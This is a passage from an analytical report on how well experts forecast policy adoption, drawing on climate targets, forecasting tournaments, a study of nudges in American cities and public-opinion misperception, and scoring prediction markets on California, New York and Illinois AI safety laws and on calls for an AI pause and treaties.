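Defenders of ambitious targets say these targets are tools for changing policy and should not be judged as forecasts. Campaigners and courts can cite a target as a standard, and investors can use it to judge where policy is heading. If a country aims to cut emissions by 40% and achieves 25%, it may still have done better than one that aimed for 10% and succeeded.

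Some evidence supports this. Jewell and Cherp credit European Union targets, together with shared expertise and imported technology, with the rapid spread of renewable electricity in countries that joined the union later. Germany responded to the debate that followed the Toronto conference by promising in 1990 to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by at least 25% by 2005. It missed the target, but its emissions fell substantially, partly because industry in the former East Germany collapsed. German solar subsidies also helped create the market in which panels became cheap.

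Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared countries with and without commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. They estimated in 2012 that a commitment reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But it did not reduce the emissions caused by what the country consumed, since people bought more goods made elsewhere. On this evidence, the treaty mostly moved emissions from one country to another.

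The evidence for the Paris Agreement is larger in scale but harder to interpret. When governments adopted it, their policies were projected to lead to roughly 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2025, the projection was 2.8°C. Cheaper technology accounts for part of this drop, and would have done so under a weaker target. Its effect is difficult to separate from the agreement's, because the policies that governments adopted to meet their targets helped make the technology cheaper.

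Ambition can also backfire. Jewell and Cherp mention the concern that a government pursuing many difficult measures at once may use up its political support and achieve less. The French government abandoned a rise in fuel tax after it set off the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. A target is most likely to help when it leads to policies that create their own supporters, as solar subsidies did, and least likely when voters notice the costs first.

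Officials who treat a target as a forecast also risk preparing for too little warming. If most of the scientists in these surveys are right, a city that designs its flood defences for 1.5°C of warming will build them too low.

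## Tests of how well experts predict political outcomes, 1984–2026

Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have scored many thousands of expert forecasts, most of them about elections, conflicts, economies or the results of experiments. Nobody can yet score climate scientists' predictions for 2100. In one study, experts were about right on the overall rate at which city governments would adopt a proposal, but they misunderstood the reasons.

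### Tetlock's long study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in 1984 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants included political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. A typical question had three possible answers, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) counts about 29,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably by counting the three probabilities in each answer separately.

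Tetlock compared the experts' predictions with random guesses. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all three. For a new treaty or law, "more of the same" usually means that governments will not adopt it. That rule would have correctly predicted the failure of the Baruch Plan but not the adoption of the Montreal Protocol.

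Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy more than their qualifications or access to classified information, which made little difference. Tetlock called the worse forecasters hedgehogs. They applied one big idea to many subjects and often called events certain or impossible. The better forecasters, whom he called foxes, drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock had asked experts in advance how likely an event would be if their view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then calculate how much each expert should change their confidence afterwards. Collins reports in a summary of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, that foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. If a surprise should have cut an expert's confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have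 dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

People often overstate the study's findings by citing it as proof that experts know nothing about the future. Tetlock left out questions the experts would have found too easy, as the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005), so the results cover only matters on which experts disagree. The format also helped the "chimpanzee", the study's image for random guessing, because it could choose only among three sensible answers. Tetlock notes that he had to promise the experts anonymity and gave them no contest to win, so they had little reason to do their best.

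Caplan's objection is weaker for proposals that scientists and governments argue over, because Tetlock asked about disputed questions like these. But many proposals have so little support that any informed person could predict their failure, and experts would appear more accurate if researchers counted those too.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's next study gave forecasters a strong incentive to do well. It was part of a tournament run from 2011 by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, and in the first two years they answered more than 200 questions on topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. IARPA graded their forecasts using Brier scores.

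The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won the forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, and its best method of combining their forecasts gave a probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often a bet on no change would have been right. Comparisons with other forecasters are more informative. The project beat its control group of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

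Tetlock and colleagues could estimate what had helped because the project assigned volunteers to conditions at random. Training people to avoid common errors improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did letting them work in teams or trade in prediction markets. Better ways of combining the forecasts added about 35%. One method averaged the forecasts and then moved the result away from 50%. If several people each say 70% based on different evidence, someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. Squaring the odds, for example, raises a 70% forecast (odds of about 2.3 to 1) to 84% (about 5.4 to 1).

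The project also put the best 2% of its volunteers into teams of "superforecasters". These teams did just as well the following year, although some experts had expected their luck to run out, so their success was mostly skill. Forecasters in the project were only slightly overconfident.

These results show that political forecasting can be much more accurate than Tetlock's first study suggested. But most of the questions closed within a year, and professional question writers had worded them precisely. Scientists who propose a treaty need to know whether governments will agree to something like it within perhaps a decade, and nobody has shown that superforecasters can predict that as accurately.

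### 73 proposals to American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) directly tested predictions of adoption. It followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to government. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change to how a city communicated with its residents. In one trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid within three months. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

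From March 2021 the researchers spent a year asking the city departments whether they had used any of the tested nudges after the trial ended. The departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%). Before publishing this result, the researchers asked 118 people to predict it, including 67 academic researchers, 19 people who worked in nudge units and 14 who worked in government. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare most of the predictions with the outcomes in a brief also called *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*.

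| Type of trial | Number of trials | Average prediction | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | 32% | 27% |
| The nudge had no effect or a negative one | 16 | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, but possibly due to chance | 24 | 23% | 25% |
| Clear positive effect | 33 | 47% | 30% |
| New letter or message | 52 | 30% | 12% |
| Change to an existing letter or message | 21 | 41% | 67% |

The forecasters came close to the overall rate at which cities kept the nudges. But they expected cities to be about four times as likely to keep a nudge that clearly worked as one that did not, and the actual difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They also expected it to matter only slightly whether the city had already been sending the letter, when this mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. Government workers came closest on this effect, but they predicted a gap of 22 percentage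 points, and the actual gap was 55.

The forecasters' theory helped them little, as measured by Brier scores, where lower is better. Giving every trial a 32% chance would have scored 0.20. Using the forecasters' predictions for weak, uncertain and strong evidence would have scored 0.22, slightly worse, though the gap could be due to chance. Using only the true rates for new and existing letters would have scored 0.14.

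The most likely explanation is organisational inertia. To keep using a nudge, a city that already sent the letter only had to change the wording, because it had the staff and budget in place. If the letter was new, somebody had to set up a routine for sending it after the trial ended, and usually nobody did. The researchers checked other explanations, but the gap was about the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remained when they compared trials within one city.

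Evidence did matter when cities were changing letters they already sent. They kept nine of the ten changes that clearly worked, but only five of the other eleven. The published percentages imply that cities kept just one of the 23 new letters that clearly worked. Two of the nudges they dropped had improved results by more than 20 percentage points. When asked what would help them adopt successful nudges, city officials put support from senior decision-makers first and rated stronger evidence among the least useful.

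Scientists should not assume that good evidence is enough to get a policy adopted. The officials in these cities had asked for the evidence, helped to produce it and faced little opposition, but they still dropped most of what worked. A scientist with a strong finding should therefore ask who would have to carry out the policy if the government agreed to it, and whether they already have the staff and authority. The National Institutes of Health could adopt the Asilomar rules quickly partly because it was already awarding the grants.

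### How far can letters stand for treaties?

The 27% adoption rate for these nudges is a poor guide to a proposed treaty's chances. Nobody stood to lose an industry or a weapon over a change such as a new letter about parking fines. The cities and the Behavioural Insights Team had also dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began, so the study leaves out the kind of obstacles that stopped the Baruch Plan and kept the United States from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol.

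Adoption rates also vary widely between settings. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of 633 policies that Chinese authorities tried out in some regions became national policy. In another study, 24% of 41 projects funded by the American aid agency eventually reached more than a million people. The studies defined success differently, which is another reason not to use either rate as a base rate for other settings.

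The forecasters' mistake is more likely than the rate to carry over to other areas of policy. People who study a problem know much more about the evidence than about the routines of the office that has to act on it, and this is as true of arms control as of parking fines. It is unknown whether an existing routine helps a treaty as much as it helps a letter, and governments can block a treaty for reasons unrelated to inertia.

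### Misjudging what the public wants

Forecasts of whether a policy will be adopted often depend on a guess about public opinion, and many people guess badly. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and about 1,000 other adults in Germany to predict the results of a survey experiment on school spending in 2020. Some people in the experiment learned how much the country spent per pupil before they answered, and others received no information.

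| Share of the public wanting more school spending | Actual | Professors' prediction | Other adults' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| After learning current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |

The professors' predictions were much more accurate than the other adults', and they predicted the effect of the information very well. But both groups underestimated support for spending. Professors who specialised in the economics of education did no better than the rest. The study measured predictions of opinion, not of whether any government would raise spending.

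Americans make a larger mistake about public support for climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 people. Between 66% and 80% supported each of several major policies, but respondents estimated national support at 37% to 43% on average. A campaigner who shared this belief might drop a popular proposal, thinking too few people supported it.

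True support may be somewhat lower than the surveys indicate, because some people hide unpopular opinions. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* tests for this in Germany and the United States with list experiments, in which half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it. Supporting a policy in a survey also has no consequences for the respondent. Voters in Washington State twice rejected carbon taxes in ballot measures.

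Legislators misjudge their own voters too. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 American politicians estimated opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made the larger errors. In an earlier version of the study, quoted by the politics site Good Authority, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 percentage points. Legislators in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also overestimate how conservative their voters are.

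Politicians' misjudgments of public opinion make their votes harder to predict. If 65% of a district supports a new regulation but its representative believes that only 45% does, the representative may vote against it for fear of losing the next election. A scientist relying on an accurate poll would then wrongly expect a vote in favor. Showing the representative the poll might help, although politicians do not always change their positions when they learn the facts.

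Scientists may be more like the unelected people who work around politics. The Niskanen Center interview *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by the political scientist Alexander Furnas, who found that officials, lobbyists and media figures overestimate how many people share their opinions. Furnas says that Republicans in this group slightly overestimated how conservative the public was, while Democrats overestimated how liberal it was. A scientist who strongly favours a rule could therefore easily overestimate its support, even though the public tends to underestimate support for climate policy.

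### Do people expect what they want?

People often predict the outcomes they prefer. In surveys taken before the American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that voters who expected their own candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. This does not prove that hope caused the expectation, because people who favour a candidate also tend to have friends and read newspapers that favour the same candidate. In 2007 Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments and found little good evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, except in games of chance.

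Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked fans of American football to predict games every week of the 2008 season. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. They were just as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks.

There is much less evidence about people who make policy proposals. No study found for this report compares scientists' predictions about their own proposals with what happened. The closest evidence comes from the 19 nudge-unit staff in the city study, who were judging work like their own. They predicted that 37% would be adopted, while forecasters as a whole predicted 32% and the actual rate was 27%. Wishful thinking could explain their higher prediction, but the group is very small, and its members may have worked with governments that were more willing to adopt changes.

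Researchers are also too optimistic about whether policies will work. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects. More confident forecasters were less accurate, and specialists in a field did no better than others. Wishful thinking could explain the overestimates, but so could journals publishing successes more readily than failures.

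People do not always expect the outcomes they want. In recent surveys, most climate scientists expected governments to miss the targets that many of these scientists support.

### Feedback, base rates and averaging

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to practice in making explicit predictions, soon learning whether they were right, and adjusting. A scientist may propose a treaty once in a career and wait ten years for the outcome, by which time the proposal has changed too much to tell whether the original forecast was correct. Scientists could get more practice by forecasting smaller steps, such as whether a committee will approve a bill by June.

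Feedback does not always help. The football fans had plenty of it, and the politicians Broockman and Skovron studied did not correct their view of their voters after campaigns and elections. The Good Judgment Project participants who improved with practice may have been less attached to the outcomes.

Base rates help people who rely on them. Grewenig and colleagues told one group of German adults that 78% of people in a similar survey the year before had wanted more school spending. The true answer was 77%, so repeating that number would have put them within one point, but their average prediction was 53%, only six points above that of people who weren't told it. They presumably found the number surprising and moved part of the way towards it.

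The easiest way to improve predictions is to average several people's, because their individual mistakes partly cancel. If three people predict that cities will adopt 10%, 30% and 50% of nudges, two of them are far off, but their average of 30% is three points from the truth. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope collected forecasts from 208 academic experts of how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a simple task. The average forecast did well, and much better than a typical individual's.

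But averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. The 118 forecasters in the city study expected evidence to matter more than it did, and adding more people like them would not have corrected this. Most American forecasters in the 1940s likewise expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb later than it did. A group of physicists would probably improve its forecasts more by adding a legislator's aide or a trade negotiator than by adding another physicist.

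Prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, combine forecasts and reward accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares markets with poll-based statistical models over the month before the 2024 American elections. In Pennsylvania, Polymarket had an average Brier score of 0.18, while FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.25, no better than saying 50% every day. Markets also did better in the other six battleground states, but the same candidate won all seven, so the seven results are not independent. Markets with little trading were less accurate. A market on whether governments will adopt a scientist's draft treaty would probably attract few traders and might have to stay open for years.

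## AI researchers and national legislation, 2023–2026

In 2023 AI researchers began asking legislators for binding rules on the most capable AI models. By December 2026 three American states had passed such laws, but Congress had not. The state laws mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Stronger measures, such as licences and a ban on releasing dangerous models, have failed so far.

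### What researchers asked for

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made typical proposals in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They also called for outside audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Many researchers wanted companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

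| Request | American law by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences to develop or release the most capable models | None |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | No new law for these models, though ordinary negligence law still applies |
| Outside testing or audits | Illinois, with annual audits from 2028 |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | California since January 2026, and New York and Illinois from January 2027 |

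Some company leaders made similar requests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023, but in August 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would not have required licences.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who agreed to explain AI risk to a state senator and used the drive to his office to plan what to say.

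The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The first version required developers to determine whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The final text dropped this test. In August 2024, Wiener made further changes after Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked him to remove a proposed state agency and limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger.

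The final version of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

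### Supporters and opponents

Independent researchers disagreed about the bill. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell supported it, as did Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and the AI educator Andrew Ng opposed it. Few of them were completely disinterested. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation had sponsored the bill, and Li had recently started an AI company.

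*SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a supporter's summary of the debate, describes a letter in which OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. But OpenAI also backed a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to all state regulation of AI. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, called the decision difficult and said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it, although most of the companies opposed it.

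Few of these people said how likely the bill was to become law. In August the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* called the governor's decision "up in the air". Some supporters thought a veto unlikely. Participants in the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* compared estimates of about 50% with a base rate of 15% for Newsom's vetoes. The base rate was a poor guide because most bills that reach a governor do not face campaigns by some of the state's largest companies and several members of Congress.

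### Why Newsom vetoed it

Both houses passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

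Supporters of SB 1047 doubted that Newsom had vetoed it for being too narrow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that a broader bill would have been even more likely to fail, and suspected that the real reason was lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambition. A year later Newsom signed a law that also applied only to the largest models, so narrow scope cannot have been a decisive objection. But he had also asked for more evidence, and he signed the second law after experts he had appointed produced a report.

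Political pressure probably mattered too. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, several Democrats in Congress called for a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was a prominent opponent. Newsom had publicly warned on 17 September that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry. Investors seemed less worried, since Mowshowitz found that the share prices of leading technology companies did not move much that day or on the first trading day after the veto.

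Newsom vetoed the bill despite public support for it. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, had helped to word a poll that found 62% in favour and 25% against. Most voters had thought little about the subject, so Newsom had less to fear from them than from a well-organised industry.

### How SB 53 differed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Li and two other academics to recommend rules. In their final report, published in June 2025, they supported public disclosure and incident reporting. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. Li had opposed the first bill, so the report also gave Wiener a good indication of what sceptics could accept.

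| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that use over 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million | Developers of models that use over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Severity of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
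| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan, with no minimum standard of safety |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
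| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | No separate reports | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Large computing providers | Must check customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks |
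| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, whether or not there is harm |
| Updating the rules | State agency, with approval from a new nine-member board | State department advises the legislature |

SB 53 is much weaker overall. A company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million under SB 1047 for a first violation that caused harm, but faces a fine of at most $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 also counts fewer events as incidents. SB 1047 required a company to report the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but SB 53 counts such a theft only if it results in death or injury, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

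The new law is stronger in a few respects. The attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its plan, before anyone gets hurt. The reports on internal use are also new, and they matter because a company may run a powerful model for months before releasing it.

SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. Legislators responded to opponents by removing audits planned for 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents still complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

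Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. According to the law's findings, major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. The law therefore added little cost for a company like Anthropic and required its competitors to publish plans too. Anthropic's support was weaker evidence of the bill's merits than support from someone with no commercial interest in the field, but it was useful evidence that the industry could accept the rules.

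### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to make it more like SB 53. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, developers with annual revenue over $500 million will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

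Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and most of which takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the law is the first at the state level to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped the same requirement ten months before Illinois's governor signed SB 315. The audits have not begun, so it is too early to say how thorough they will be.

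### Congress and the state laws

Much of federal politicians' effort on AI has gone into trying to stop states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect the next month.

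Supporters of federal safety rules have had less success. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a government testing programme before release. Congress has not passed it.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite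 it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed stronger federal powers the following month.

A company and an independent researcher can want the same federal law for different reasons. One national rule would save developers from complying with several state laws, so a company might accept weaker safety requirements in exchange for it. A researcher concerned only with safety would have no reason to make that trade unless the state laws were likely to fail anyway.

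### Scoring the forecasts

Prediction markets gave advance probabilities for some of these proposals. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money. The table shows the probability that each proposal would become law and the Brier score for that single forecast.

| Proposal and market | Date | Probability | Became law? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Polymarket, before the price fell | 17 September 2024 | 46% | No | 0.21 |
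| SB 1047, Polymarket, after the price fell | 17 September 2024 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| SB 1047, Manifold | 20 September 2024 | 26% | No | 0.07 |
| California AI safety law in 2025, Manifold | January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| The same | June 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| The same | 13 September 2025 | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025, Manifold | January 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
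| The same | June 2025 | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |
| The same | 13 September 2025 | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |

The Polymarket prices come from Mowshowitz. The 26% appears beside Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, where traders gave a veto a 77% chance. The New York question's title does not make clear whether it required the governor's signature, but she signed the bill before the end of the year.

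Traders were roughly undecided about SB 1047 until Newsom criticised it, and then became fairly confident that he would veto it. Ball said afterwards that those remarks had made the veto obvious to anyone paying attention, and that traders should have been more certain. They still did much better than someone relying on the 15% base rate for vetoes, who would have given the bill an 85% chance of being signed and received a Brier score of 0.72.

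Forecasts for 2025 were too low. On 13 September the California Senate gave SB 53 final legislative approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* still gave a safety law a 52% chance. Only about a dozen people had traded in that market, so the price may have been out of date. These are only three separate events, two of them decided by the same governor, so they are weak evidence of how well calibrated the markets are.

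Some written predictions were too pessimistic. After the 2024 veto of SB 1047, Mowshowitz wrote that it was probably the lightest well-designed bill California would ever get. A commenter on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* predicted that powerful opponents would get the next bill vetoed too. Hendrycks was more accurate in saying that a workable approach was "on the immediate horizon". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, also thought supporters could use what they had learned to write a better-targeted bill.

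Expert surveys are less useful for predicting legislation. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading developers should do, and 98% agreed that they should commission outside audits of their models. The next year Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible various safety measures were. Outside audits before release and incident reports were among the highest rated. Neither team asked whether a legislature would require these measures. California adopted a requirement for incident reports, but audit requirements failed there twice, once through Newsom's veto and once through amendments. The experts had rated both measures highly, so their ratings could not have predicted this difference.

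### Did advocates ask for too much?

Researchers and their allies overestimated how willing legislators would be to accept licensing, which has made no progress in the United States. It is less clear that they misjudged legislators on SB 1047. The bill passed both houses and needed only the governor's signature, so it was politically feasible, and its supporters at most misjudged how likely he was to sign it. Those who put its chances at about even in August made a reasonable estimate, since traders still gave it similar odds two weeks before the veto.

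Strong bills may have made weaker ones easier to pass. The veto of SB 1047 led directly to the expert report on which Wiener based SB 53. According to *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy*, Anthropic said its support for SB 53 reflected lessons from the earlier attempt. New York legislators also passed a strong bill before agreeing to a weaker one. Wiener and his allies do not seem to have planned this, since they campaigned hard for SB 1047 and he called the veto a setback.

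SB 53, the weaker bill, might have passed even if Wiener had not introduced SB 1047 first. Several companies had started publishing safety plans before the veto, and AI was improving quickly, so legislators had more reason to act in 2025 than a year earlier. There is strong evidence that SB 1047 shaped SB 53, but only moderate evidence that it made a law more likely.

The Illinois case suggests that a weak law can also lead to a stronger one. Illinois legislators could see that California had required published plans without driving away the industry, and they then added the audits that California had rejected. If other states copy Illinois, California's weak 2025 law may have done more to bring about outside audits than its strong 2024 bill.

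## AI pauses and international agreements, 2023–2026

Since 2023, AI researchers have also asked for limits that no single legislature can impose, from a six-month pause to a treaty against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task). No government had adopted any of them by December 2026. But by then the heads of the largest AI companies supported slowing development in some form, and the United States and China had begun to discuss AI risks.

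### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted companies to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and Musk was already setting up his own AI company, xAI.

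The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter did not estimate their chances of getting the pause they called for. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but that no company could pause alone. He also said the letter had more impact than he had expected. This suggests he hoped mainly to start a debate, but he said it after the request for a pause had failed.

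Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought six months was far too short. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide ban, enforced if necessary by air strikes on illegal data centres. He did not claim that governments were close to agreeing, and wrote that the demand could succeed only if policy makers realised their own children would die without a ban.

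Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compares the task to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is questioning the pause's usefulness, not its feasibility. His objection also addresses only half of the letter's purpose, since governments could have used the six months to prepare rules whatever the models could do.

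In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The organisers gave no deadline and did not say who would enforce the ban. The lack of detail made it easier for people with little else in common to sign, but left governments with nothing specific to adopt.

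### Treaties and an atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and restrict their use. They thought tracking computing power and electricity gave "some hope" that this could work. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. In 2025 member states instead set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which can inspect AI systems.

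The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's AI law. They think the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They distinguish workability from feasibility more clearly than the Acheson–Lilienthal Report did in 1946.

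Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their 2025 book. Inspectors would assume that anyone who broke the treaty's limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove a motive. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's ban on national uranium mines would also have required no proof of motive.

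### The employees' letter

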